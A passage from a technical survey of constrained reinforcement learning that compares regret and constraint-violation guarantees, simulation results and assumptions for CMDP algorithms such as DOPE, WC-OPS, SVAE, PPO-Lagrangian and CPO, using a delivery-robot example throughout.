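One way to avoid this impossibility result is to compare the algorithm with fewer policies. Zhu and colleagues, for example, compare OMDPD only with policies that meet the budget in every episode. In the lobby example, such a policy can take the lobby in at most a third of the first 500 shifts, even if the crowd later leaves. Ding and Lavaei (2023) instead limit how much the rewards and costs may change in total.

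Another option is to aim for only a share of the optimal reward. The algorithm of Stradi, Germano and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning in CMDPs*, guarantees a share of about $\rho/(1+\rho)$, with signed violation of order $\sqrt K$. Here $\rho$ is the margin that a single policy can keep in every episode, whatever costs the adversary chooses. For one-step episodes, a simple mixture shows where this share comes from. Follow the policy with margin $\rho$ with probability $1/(1+\rho)$, and the best fixed policy otherwise. The best policy can exceed the budget by at most 1 in any episode, so the mixture's excess is at most

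$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot 1-\frac{1}{1+\rho}\cdot\rho = 0,$$

and it earns at least $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best policy's reward.

The same algorithm has $\sqrt K$ regret and signed violation when the costs come from a fixed distribution, and it doesn't need $\rho$ or the type of costs as input. However, its guarantee under adversarial costs is weak when the margin $\rho$ is small, with a share of only 9 percent at $\rho=0.1$. For one-step episodes with a single budget, the theorem also requires $\rho$ to be at least $\sqrt{20}\,K^{-1/8}$, which means at least about 16 trillion episodes when $\rho=0.1$.

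## Simulations on small problems

The constants in the bounds are so large that the theorems give little information about runs of realistic length. Several of the papers therefore also test their algorithms on small artificial problems. The experimenters know the true model, so they can calculate the exact expected cost of every policy the learner plays instead of estimating it from noisy observed costs.

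| Study | Problem | $S$ | $A$ | $H$ | Runs | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bura and colleagues | Three states in a circle | 3 | 2 | 6 | 20 | Not stated in the text |
| Bura and colleagues | Media streaming | 21 | 2 | 10 | 20 | Not stated in the text |
| Bura and colleagues | Inventory control | 7 | Up to 7 | 7 | 20 | Not stated in the text |
| Yu and colleagues | Three states, random moves | 3 | 2 | 30 | 5 | 200,000 |
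| Müller and colleagues | Random problem | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4,000 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Random problem | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80,000 |

### DOPE and its rivals

In the three-state problem, the agent can move to the next state on the circle or stay where it is. Moving has no cost. Staying incurs a cost of 1, against a budget of 3 per episode, and yields a value equal to the state's number. Bura and colleagues describe this value as a second cost to minimise, but then the agent could incur no cost by always moving. The problem makes more sense if the value is a reward, as in the later version by Yu and colleagues. The best policy is then to go to state 3 and stay there for three steps, which earns 9.

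The second problem models a device that plays a video from a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each step, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service in no more than 5 of 10 steps on average. In the third problem, a shop orders stock for a week and must limit its purchase and storage costs.

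DOPE and OptPess-LP, which both start from a safe baseline policy, never violated the constraints in any of the three problems. OptCMDP, which plans with optimistic costs, had lower regret than DOPE in the streaming and inventory problems but repeatedly exceeded the budget. The three-state test also included AlwaysSafe, a 2021 method by Simão, Jansen and Spaan for problems whose safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest. It also stayed within budget, but its regret grew linearly.

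DOPE and OptPess-LP differed mainly in how long they kept to the baseline policy. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then roughly like a square root. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly after DOPE's had slowed, because its large cost penalty kept it at the baseline policy.

### The waiting period in numbers

DOPE's waiting period is of order $S^2AH^4/d^2$. In the streaming problem, the baseline uses the fast service once per episode on average, so $d=4$ and

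$$\frac{21^2\times 2\times 10^4}{4^2} \approx 551{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

before constants and logarithms. The same formula gives 4,050 episodes for the three-state problem, where the baseline's cost is 0.6.

These figures are hard to compare with the experiments. Bura and colleagues write that they set the waiting period as their theorem specifies, but the theorem gives only an order of magnitude, and they don't report the number they used or the length of the runs in the text. The baseline's cost is also uncertain, because the main text sets it at a fifth of the budget while the appendix gives a tenth for the streaming problem, which would lower the formula's result to about 436,000. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to take these settings from the released code.

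One can instead estimate the wait from the published confidence radii. Suppose $K$ is 10 million, $\delta=0.01$, the device plays a packet in half of the steps, and the baseline's visits at each step are spread evenly over five buffer levels. The baseline's pessimistic cost then falls within the budget after about 1.1 million episodes, twice the formula's figure. The constants and logarithms lengthen the wait, but the problem's structure shortens it, because the buffer changes by at most one packet per step and so each action has only three possible next states.

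The algorithm isn't given this structure in advance, so its penalty includes a term for each of the 21 states, even if a transition to that state has never occurred. At the end of the estimated wait, about a quarter of the penalty comes from 18 impossible next states.

Under the same assumptions, OptPess-LP would stay with its baseline for about 180 million episodes, because it multiplies its cost radius by $1+HS$, which is 211 here. This agrees with the experiments, where the two algorithms differed by far more than the factor of $\sqrt S$, about 4.6, between their regret bounds.

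Bura and colleagues also tried several baselines and found somewhat lower regret when the baseline's cost was closer to the budget, whereas the waiting-period formula implies the opposite. In the three-state problem, every unit of budget yields the same reward, so halving the margin $d$ halves the loss per episode. Halving $d$ also quadruples the formula's waiting period, so the total loss during the wait should double. The actual waits may have differed less between baselines than the formula implies.

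### DOPE+ against DOPE

Yu and colleagues made the three-state problem harder by adding random moves and noisy observations. The costly action earns $1/3$, $2/3$ or 1, depending on the state, and moves the agent on with probability 0.8. The free action earns nothing and keeps the agent in place with probability 0.8. Episodes last 30 steps, the budget is 18 and the baseline costs 15. Over 200,000 episodes, both algorithms had zero violation, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

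With $d=3$, the waiting-period formulas give 1.62 million episodes for DOPE and 54,000 for DOPE+. Under its formula, DOPE would have run its baseline for the entire experiment. The experimenters instead ran each baseline until the linear program had a solution.

With the penalty in the DOPE+ theorem, the optimization program would never have had a feasible solution. The term with the constant $10^4$ comes to about 39 billion divided by the number of visits. After 200,000 visits, that is still 196,000 per step, against a budget of 18 for the whole episode. DOPE+ would therefore have played its baseline policy throughout. In the experiment, its regret was lower than DOPE's, so the experiment must have used smaller constants.

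DOPE's published radii are much smaller but would probably have had the same effect. If the baseline visits all six state-action pairs equally often, the penalties still add up to about 46 per episode at the end of the run. The comparison therefore depends on the constants the experimenters chose for each algorithm and is weak evidence for the factor of $\sqrt H$ between the two regret bounds.

### Oscillation and damping

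Müller and colleagues tested whether the plain primal-dual method oscillates while it learns an unknown model. They drew rewards and transitions at random and required a second reward to stay above a threshold. They set this second reward to one minus the first, plus a little noise, so that the two goals conflict. If they had drawn it independently, the two rewards would have been almost uncorrelated, and a policy could have met the constraint easily.

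The plain method's policies kept swinging between violation and excessive caution through all 4,000 episodes. The damped method's swings died down. Its positive violation and positive-part regret were lower, but the plain method did better on the signed measures. Dual versions of both methods, which solve a planning problem before every episode, behaved similarly.

These results come from settings that the theorem doesn't cover. For $K=4{,}000$, the theorem sets the damping weight $\tau$ to 0.31 and the step size $\eta$ to at most 0.0005. The experimenters tried damping weights of 0.01 and 0.02 and step sizes from 0.05 to 0.2.

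Apart from error terms, the distance from the damped solution is multiplied by $1-\eta\tau$ each episode. With the theorem's settings, at least half of the initial distance would remain after 4,000 episodes, while even the slowest hand-picked combination leaves only about 14 percent. The smaller $\tau$ also brings the damped solution closer to the true one.

The experimenters also reduced the exploration bonus to $0.08/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. With $\delta=0.01$, the theorem's expression for the bonus is about 300 times as large, leaving out its constant. The proof requires optimistic estimates, which a bonus this small no longer guarantees.

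The reported results for each method come from whichever of six configurations had the best positive measures. That is reasonable for a comparison in simulation, but a robot learning among people would have to run all six, and the bumps in the five discarded runs would count too.

### Shrinking the safety margin by 100,000

Zuo and colleagues test FlexDOME, which combines damping with a shrinking safety margin, on problems with a similar conflict. They give each state-action pair a reward of 0 or 1 and set the constraint signal to one minus the reward. The signal's expected total has to reach half its highest achievable value. They compare FlexDOME with the plain method and with the damped method of Kitamura and colleagues.

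FlexDOME's violation stayed close to zero, while the violation of the other two methods kept growing. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than the method of Kitamura and colleagues. Its results hardly changed in another test, where the threshold varied randomly and FlexDOME had to estimate its mean. Removing the damping brought the oscillations back, so the margin alone was not enough to prevent them.

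The theorem's margin would be too large to be useful at this scale. Even if the Slater margin were 2.5, the largest possible for this problem, the theorem's margin would still be about 4,900 in the last episode, although the signal's total can't exceed 5. The proof starts to bound violation only when the theorem's margin falls to half of the Slater margin, which would take about $10^{27}$ episodes.

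The experimenters multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$, which brings it down to about 0.05 in the last episode, and the exploration bonus by $10^{-3}$. Larger margins reduced violation but increased regret. The experiment supports the idea of a shrinking margin, but the theorem doesn't help a user choose its size. A user who doesn't know the environment would have to guess, and too small a guess leads to violations.

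The problem is also simpler than its 20 states suggest, because the reward and the constraint signal always add up to 5 per episode. If the constraint limits the best achievable reward, every unit of reward above the optimum is a unit of violation, and every unit below it is a unit of regret. The learner therefore can't incur both in the same episode. The experiment tests how well an algorithm settles at the right trade-off, but not whether it can find policies that improve both reward and constraint satisfaction.

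### Rates, rare failures and hard cases

Simulations can show how long a cautious phase lasts and whether oscillations persist, but they measure growth rates poorly. When the number of episodes $K$ grows tenfold, a total that grows like $\sqrt K$ rises by a factor of 3.2, compared with 7.2 for $K^{6/7}$, 8.5 for $K^{13/14}$, and 10 for linear growth. With five noisy runs, the last two are hard to tell apart. Müller and colleagues warn that the plain method's positive violation can look sublinear in their plots, but they conclude that it grows linearly because the individual policies keep oscillating.

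A few runs also can't confirm a small probability of failure. DOPE's theorem allows a failure in up to $5\delta$ of runs, or 5 percent for $\delta=0.01$. If the true rate were 14 percent, 20 runs would still all be free of violations about one time in 20. Five runs would all be free of violations equally often at a failure rate of 45 percent. The evidence for a failure rate of a few percent or less comes from the proof, which applies only if the algorithm uses the proof's confidence intervals, without shrinking their constants.

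Randomly generated problems are also unlikely to include the hardest cases. In the lower bound with two buildings, the lobby's bump rate exceeds the budget by only $1/(8\sqrt K)$, which is about 0.0004 for 80,000 episodes. An algorithm can do well on every random problem in a test and still fail when the difference is this small.

Finally, none of these problems has more than 21 states, yet DOPE's linear program for the streaming problem has about 8,800 variables. Bura and colleagues leave to future work larger problems, in which a learner has to generalise between states instead of keeping a count for each.

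## What the theorems assume and what happens without each assumption

An experimenter can build a simulation that meets every assumption of a theorem, but a real problem may violate some of them. For example, a robot in a building may never see the same camera image twice, and the crowd in the lobby may change from month to month. Each assumption supports a particular step of the proofs. Most can be replaced with weaker assumptions, but this usually requires more data or computation, or gives a weaker guarantee.

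### States that never repeat

Tabular proofs rely on repeated visits to state-action pairs, because the confidence interval for a pair shrinks only when the agent returns to it. If the states are camera images and no image repeats, the intervals never shrink.

Linear function approximation lets the learner carry over what it learns from one state to another. A known feature map describes each pair by a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $D$ numbers. The assumption is that

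$$p_h(s'\mid s,a) = \mu_h(s')^\top\phi(s,a)$$

for some unknown vectors $\mu_h(s')$, and that rewards and costs are also linear in $\phi$. The confidence radius is then proportional to

$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\,\phi(s,a)}\,,\qquad \Lambda_h = I+\sum_{\text{earlier visits at step }h}\phi\,\phi^\top .$$

If every pair has its own feature, this expression equals $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits, much like the tabular radius. A visit to one pair also narrows the intervals of any others that share its features. Summed over the pairs the agent visits, the expression is of order $H\sqrt{DK}$, regardless of the number of states.

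The assumption is demanding, because the probability of every next state has to be linear in the same $D$ features.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) achieves zero violation in this setting. Its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP (optimistic-pessimistic softmax exploration), needs the feature map, a safe baseline policy and the baseline margin $d$, though it can estimate $d$ by running the baseline. It can't use DOPE's linear program, whose size grows with the number of states. The usual Lagrangian argument also fails, because the algorithm truncates impossible value estimates, and truncated values are no longer linear in the occupancy measure. Efroni and colleagues had the same problem with truncation in the tabular case.

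OPSE-LCMDP instead searches for a suitable multiplier $\lambda$. For any given $\lambda$, backward induction yields the policy

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\tfrac1\kappa\big(\bar Q_{r,h}(s,a)-\lambda\,\bar Q_{c,h}(s,a)\big)\Big),$$

where $\bar Q_r$ is an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come, $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, and a small $\kappa$ makes the policy nearly deterministic. Before each episode, the algorithm distinguishes three cases:

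- If the pessimistic cost exceeds the budget even at the largest allowed $\lambda$, it plays the baseline.
- If the policy for $\lambda=0$ is already within the budget, it plays that policy.
- Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the interval between a $\lambda$ that fails the test and one that passes, and plays the policy for the passing end.

The algorithm therefore plays only the baseline and policies that have passed the pessimistic test, so with high probability every episode is safe. The expected cost may be very sensitive to $\lambda$, with a sensitivity factor of up to order $(KH)^H$, but the number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of this factor. For the delivery robot over 100,000 shifts, this means about 420 halvings per shift. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs, which allowed constraint violation, needs computation that grows like $K^H$.

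The regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\frac{D^{2.5}H^4\sqrt K}{d}+\frac{D^3H^4}{d^2}\Big),$$

where the second term comes from playing the baseline. With 10 features, 20 steps and two actions, the leading term is smaller than that of DOPE+ only if there are more than 20,000 states. With $d=2$, the second term is 40 million, before constants and logarithms.

With a simulator, the learner doesn't have to query every state. The algorithm in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* queries only about $D$ state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all other pairs. It needs on the order of $D^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples for relaxed feasibility and $D^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\rho^2)$ for strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore increases the bound by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\rho^2)$, the same as in the tabular case.

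Continuous motion requires a different kind of prior knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost change between nearby states, a known kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are), and a known bound on how complex the dynamics are when expressed with that kernel.

### Features that the learner has to find

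In a low-rank CMDP, transitions have the same linear form, but the features are unknown. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a finite list of candidate models that contains the true one. In each round, the algorithm selects the candidate that makes the observed transitions most likely and uses its features to compute the exploration bonus. The guarantees depend on the list's length only through its logarithm.

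To find the right features, the learner needs data on all actions, including poor ones. In round $k$ it goes to a state that its latest policy would reach, then takes three actions in a row. Each action is random with probability $\epsilon_k=k^{-p}$ and otherwise follows the latest policy. The computed policies have regret and signed violation of order $K^{1/2+p}$, and taking the random actions adds order $K^{1-p}$ to each. The two exponents are equal at $p=1/4$, which gives order $K^{3/4}$ for both measures.

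Setting $p=0$ lowers the bound for the computed policies to $\sqrt K$, but then all three actions are random in every round, and the bound doesn't count the harm they do. A robot could bump into people while taking these random actions and still satisfy the bound, as long as the policies it computed were good.

A second version of the algorithm bounds positive violation. It raises the multiplier until a policy passes a pessimistic cost test, but stops at $K^{1/4}$ and plays the last candidate policy even if it fails the test. Regret and positive violation are both of order $K^{7/8}$ when the random actions are included.

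Both versions require the Slater condition and allow constraint violations. In each round, the agent takes about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 20 for $\gamma=0.95$, to reach the state where it tries its three actions, and the bounds don't fully include these steps.

### No room below the budget

Most Lagrangian methods need the Slater condition because it bounds the multiplier by $H/\rho$. OptPrimalDual-CMDP and CPD-PO take a similar quantity as an input. OptCMDP and OMDPD achieve sublinear violation without the condition, but OMDPD must observe the full cost function after every episode.

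Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, remove Slater's condition for a learner that observes only the rewards and costs of its own actions. An earlier method for the same setting bounded regret and signed violation by the smaller of $\sqrt K/\rho^2$ and $K^{3/4}$. With $\rho=0.1$, the first is smaller only after 100 million episodes, and with $\rho=0$ only the $K^{3/4}$ bound applies.

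Their algorithm, WC-OPS (weighted constrained optimistic policy search), doesn't use a multiplier. In each episode it builds a set $\mathcal Q_k$ of occupancy measures that are possible under some plausible transition model and meet the budget under optimistic costs. It then takes a small step towards higher reward and stays inside the set:

$$q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{q\in\mathcal Q_k}\Big\{\hat\ell_k^\top q+\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_k)\Big\},$$

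where $\hat\ell_k$ estimates the reward that each action fails to earn.

As in OptCMDP, optimism keeps $\pi^*$ available in every episode with high probability, and any violation comes from estimation errors that shrink as the learner collects more data. Regret and positive violation are therefore both of order $\sqrt K$ for any value of $\rho$.

As usual, the constant is large. If the robot's budget were 3 bumps, its margin would be zero and the lobby would exceed the budget by 4 bumps per shift. With $\delta=0.01$, the theorem's bound on positive violation falls below the violation from always taking the lobby only after about 3.7 billion shifts.

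WC-OPS also handles costs chosen by an adversary. Once the observed violation exceeds a threshold of order $\sqrt K$, the algorithm gives more weight to recent costs, so the set $\mathcal Q_k$ tracks changes in the costs. Signed violation stays of order $\sqrt K$ even without the Slater condition. The algorithm is guaranteed a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the reward the best policy could earn without a budget constraint, where $\rho$ is now the margin that a policy keeps in every state and action it visits, so the fraction is zero when that margin is zero.

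For zero violation, a positive margin remains necessary, since the lower bound on regret contains $1/\rho$.

### Rewards and costs that change

If rewards and costs come from fixed distributions, averages of past observations predict the future. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, let the distributions change and measure the change by how far each episode lies from a fixed reference. For a single cost, the measure is

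$$C=\min_{c}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{h,s,a}\big|\,\mathbb E[c_{k,h}(s,a)]-c_h(s,a)\,\big| .$$

They define the same quantity for rewards and use the larger of the two. Regret and positive violation are then of order $\sqrt K+C$.

When $C$ is known, the algorithm widens its confidence radius after $n$ visits by

$$\frac Cn+\frac CK .$$

The first term covers the worst case, in which all of the change affects these $n$ observations and shifts their average by up to $C/n$. The second covers the difference between the reference and the average over the whole run. Over all visits to a pair, the first term sums to only about $C\log K$.

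If $C$ is unknown, the learner runs several copies of the algorithm with different guesses for $C$. A second learning algorithm chooses which copy to follow in each episode, based on the reward and positive violation of the copies it has tried. The rate in $K$ and $C$ stays the same.

Suppose a trade fair raises the lobby's bump rate by 0.2 per step. With 20 steps and two actions in the lobby, each shift during the fair adds 8 to $C$. If the fair affects 100 shifts out of a million, $C$ is 800 and $\sqrt K$ is 1,000, so the fair hardly affects the bound's rate. If it affects 1 percent of all shifts, $C$ is 80,000 and dominates the bound.

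The measure is poorly suited to steady change. If the bump rate rose evenly from 0.25 to 0.45 over the run, its average distance from the best reference would be 0.05, and $C$ would be $2K$. The bound would be linear in $K$, which is consistent with the impossibility result for adversarial costs. Ding and Lavaei measure the total change over time, which suits steady change better, but they bound only signed violation.

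When only the rewards change, S-OPS and MA-OPS achieve zero violation in tabular problems. With linear features, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) obtain regret and signed violation of order $K^{3/4}$ in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*. They assume the Slater condition and that the learner sees the whole reward function after it acts, not only the reward it received.

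The rate is slower because the algorithm keeps the multiplier bounded by occasionally mixing a little of the uniform policy into its own. Each mixing step enlarges the set of policies the algorithm could produce, and the confidence radius has to cover all of them, so the radius grows in proportion to the number of mixing steps. Mixing once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes gives $K^{1/4}$ steps in total, which changes the rate from $\sqrt K$ to $K^{3/4}$. Mixing less often would weaken the bound on the multiplier.

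### Learning without a fresh start

In episodic problems, the learner repeatedly samples the same quantity, the expected cost from a fixed starting distribution. Discounted problems have no fixed end, but many algorithms for them still restart the agent.

In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) study such a learner. It starts from a known safe policy, has no simulator that can be set to any state, and stays within its budgets throughout with high probability. It maximises

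$$V_r^\pi+\eta\,\log\big(b-V_c^\pi\big),$$

with one logarithm for each budget. The logarithm falls without limit as the expected cost approaches the budget, so it pushes the policy away from the boundary. Before each update, the learner estimates the gradient from a batch of trajectories that all start from the same distribution. It limits the size of the step so that the next policy remains safe even if the estimates are off by their confidence width.

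If we ignore discounting, the robot's objective with lobby probability $x$ is $10+4x+\eta\log(2-4x)$. This is largest when the remaining margin $2-4x$ equals $\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the robot takes the lobby with probability 0.475, averages 4.9 bumps and loses 0.1 deliveries.

A smaller $\eta$ gives a better policy but keeps the robot closer to the budget, where it needs more accurate estimates. The proof uses order $\eta^{-4}$ trajectories per update and order $\eta^{-2}$ updates. Setting $\eta$ to order $\varepsilon$ gives a total of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ samples, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the best comparable method that ensures only average feasibility needs $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-4})$.

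The result depends on the policy class as well as on the safe starting policy. When the expected cost is near the budget, some change to the policy's parameters must reduce it at a guaranteed rate. Without this condition, the expected cost can come within about $e^{-1/\eta}$ of the budget, and the number of samples needed becomes enormous. The policies must also keep exploring, which common softmax policies stop doing as they become deterministic. Finally, the class must be rich enough to represent good policies, because any shortfall adds an error that more data can't remove.

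Average-reward learners don't use resets, but they need a guarantee that early choices won't trap them. The delivery robot violates this condition because it stays in the first room it enters, so without a new shift it would never learn about the other. Singh and colleagues therefore assume that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single group of states. According to Efroni and colleagues, earlier always-safe methods require a safe initial policy and an ergodic MDP, whose states the agent keeps revisiting. Zheng and Ratliff's 2020 method keeps an average-reward learner safe while it explores, but Ni and Kamgarpour note that it requires known transition probabilities.

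### Limits on each step

A budget on expected episode cost lets the agent offset a high-cost step with low-cost ones. A step-wise constraint requires $c_h(s,a)\le\tau$ for every action the agent takes. If a limit of 0.25 bumps per step replaced the robot's budget of 5 bumps, the lobby would be forbidden because its cost is 0.35, and the robot would make 10 deliveries per shift instead of 12. Bumps could still occur because the limit applies to the mean cost.

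Kitamura and colleagues point out that step-wise limits can be too restrictive. For example, a drone may use a lot of energy for a short time, as long as it doesn't empty its battery. But step-wise limits make planning easier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) treats the constraint as a smaller set of allowed actions in each state, which leaves an ordinary MDP. Backward induction works again, and the agent doesn't have to randomise.

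An action can satisfy the limit and still lead to a state where every action breaks it. SVAE (safe variance-adaptive exploration), the algorithm introduced in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, therefore works with a safe subgraph, defined backwards from the last step. An action is safe if its mean cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it might lead to has a safe action at the next step.

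SVAE doesn't need a safe policy in advance, only the threshold $\tau$ and the assumption that some safe policy exists. It keeps every action whose lowest plausible cost is within the threshold and whose observed next states all have a remaining action. Among these, it plans optimistically for reward. Its regret is

$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{SAH\,K\,\mathrm{Var}^*}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,I\}}+S^2AH^2\Big).$$

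$\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. For the robot with the limit of 0.25, only the corridor is safe, so $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is 5, compared with a worst case of $H^2/4=100$. The constraint can therefore make reward learning easier by ruling out unpredictable routes.

The quantity $I$ measures how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions. An action whose cost exceeds the limit by $g$ contributes $1/g^2$. If an action is unsafe only because it may lead to a dead end, it contributes the difficulty of recognising the dead end divided by the probability of reaching it. Both actions in the lobby exceed the limit by 0.1, so $I=200$. If the door to the lobby opened only once in 100 attempts, $I$ would be 20,000.

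A lower bound in the same paper shows that reward variance and the difficulty of ruling out unsafe actions both unavoidably add to regret. The first term of the upper bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the second term is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S$.

SVAE can exceed the limit while it learns. Its total excess over all steps is at most $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2)$, where steps below the limit do not offset steps above it. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least $g$, the bound improves to $\tilde O(SAH/g+S^2AH^2)$, which grows only logarithmically with $K$.

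Methods that never violate a step-wise limit require more prior knowledge. The 2021 algorithm for linear features and a 2025 successor by Roknilamouki and colleagues use known safe actions or policies. A method by Shi and colleagues needs an initial safe subgraph and the list of possible next states for each action. In return, the bounds for step-wise safety are better than those for a per-episode budget. For linear features, the leading term that Kitamura and colleagues list for the 2025 algorithm is smaller than that of OPSE-LCMDP by a factor of $DH^2$, which is 4,000 for $D = 10$ features and $H = 20$ steps.

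### Budgets, sensors, baselines and solvers

Most of the algorithms assume the budget is known. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* allows random, unknown budgets with the same leading regret term as OptPrimalDual-CMDP. A simple calculation suggests why estimating the budget adds little. If the learner receives an independent noisy reading of the budget in every episode, the error of the average after $k$ episodes is at most of order $H/\sqrt k$. Over $K$ episodes, these errors add up to order $H\sqrt K$, which is smaller than the existing terms.

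Cost observations may also be noisy, but their mean must equal the true mean cost. Suppose the robot's bumper misses one bump in five. The robot then measures an average of 5.6 bumps in the lobby and 2.4 in the corridor. With a budget of 5, it eventually takes the lobby with probability 0.81, and its true average is 6.25 bumps. All the guarantees, including zero violation, hold for the measured cost, and more data doesn't correct the error.

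The learner needs only an upper bound on the cost of its safe baseline, not the exact cost, but a loose bound slows learning. If the corridor causes 3 bumps but the engineer can guarantee only that it causes at most 4, the margin $d$ falls from 2 to 1, which doubles the regret bound that Zuo and Stradi prove for S-OPS. For MA-OPS, only the part of the regret bound that doesn't grow with $K$ doubles.

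The theorems also tend to assume that the learner solves its planning problem exactly. The analysis of linear CMDPs with a simulator instead accepts any solver and tracks its error. Let $f$ be the larger of two errors: the solver's shortfall, relative to the largest reward per step, and the error in the estimated cost of its policy. For relaxed feasibility, the returned policy loses at most $4f$ in reward and exceeds the budget by at most $6f$. For strict feasibility, it meets the budget and loses at most

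$$\frac{16f}{\rho(1-\gamma)},$$

provided that $f\le\rho/6$. With $\gamma=0.95$, $\rho=2$ and $f=0.1$, the relaxed policy loses at most 0.4 deliveries, but the strict bound is 16 deliveries, more than the robot can earn in a shift. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.5, $f$ has to be about 0.003.

An algorithm can stay safe even with an approximate solver. OPSE-LCMDP tests each policy before playing it, so a poor plan that passes the test reduces reward but doesn't exceed the budget, provided the cost estimates are valid for that policy.

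The feature-learning step is harder to approximate. Zhou and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the most likely model exactly. A model that is almost as likely might still predict transitions badly, so a small optimisation error doesn't necessarily mean a small error in the guarantee.

Different algorithms relax these assumptions, so their guarantees don't automatically combine. OPSE-LCMDP can handle very many states but assumes fixed costs, while the algorithm for changing costs still counts visits to each state.

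| Assumption | Use in the proof | Best known relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states, visited repeatedly | Confidence intervals shrink with each visit | Zero violation with known linear features and a safe baseline; $K^{3/4}$ regret and signed violation with unknown features |
| Slater condition | Bounds the multiplier | $\sqrt K$ regret and positive violation without it (WC-OPS) |
| Fixed rewards and costs | Past averages predict future values | $\sqrt K+C$ regret and positive violation |
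| Episodes with resets | Every episode samples the same expected cost | Average-reward learning with $\sqrt T$ signed violation after $T$ steps |
| Budget on expected episode cost | Makes the constraint linear in the occupancy measure | Step-wise limits, with $\sqrt K$ regret and positive violation and no known safe policy (SVAE) |
| Known budget | Defines which policies are feasible | Random, unknown budgets with the same leading regret term |
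| Costs observed without bias | Averages approach the true cost | Random noise is allowed, but a sensor with a systematic error is not |
| Exact cost of the baseline | Determines how often the learner must play it | An upper bound on the cost is enough (S-OPS and MA-OPS) |
| Exact planning | The chosen plan is at least as good as $\pi^*$ on the estimates | With a simulator, solver errors add in proportion to the loss |

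## Deep reinforcement learning and its measured violations

In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks replace the tables of counts and averages, and several of the previous section's assumptions no longer hold. The algorithms keep some of the theory's ideas, such as a Lagrange multiplier on cost, but the evidence for their safety comes mostly from measured costs.

### PPO with a Lagrange multiplier

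Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network that turns each observation into a probability distribution over actions, and it limits how far one update can move that distribution. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei tested in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds a multiplier. It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their costs to get an estimate $\hat V_c$.
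2. Update the multiplier, $\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda+\eta\,(\hat V_c-b)\big]_+$.
3. Take gradient steps that raise the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the expected cost.

This is the plain primal-dual method without the optimistic estimates, and it can oscillate for the same reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may break its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

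For the simpler robots in the 2019 tests, a batch contained 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs had a standard deviation of 40, the average of 30 episodes would have a standard error of 7.3. For a policy that exactly met the budget of 25, the batch average could then easily fall anywhere between 11 and 39. A run of 10 million steps also allows only about 333 updates of the multiplier.

### CPO and its bound on one update

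Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy close to the budget, not only the last one. Their method, CPO, computes a new multiplier from scratch at each update, so the multiplier can't lag behind the policy. It relies on the advantage $A_c^\pi(s,a)$, the extra expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi$. For any two policies,

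$$V_c^{\pi'}-V_c^{\pi}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi',\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The learner has data only on the states that the old policy visits. CPO therefore uses those states in place of the new policy's, and keeps the two policies similar:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}\big]\le b,\qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\nu .$$

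The last condition defines a trust region of size $\nu$, using the KL divergence averaged over the visited states. The error from using the old states is at most $2\gamma\alpha/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average difference in action probabilities, where $\alpha$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. By Pinsker's inequality, that average difference is at most $\sqrt{\nu/2}$. This gives the bound after one update:

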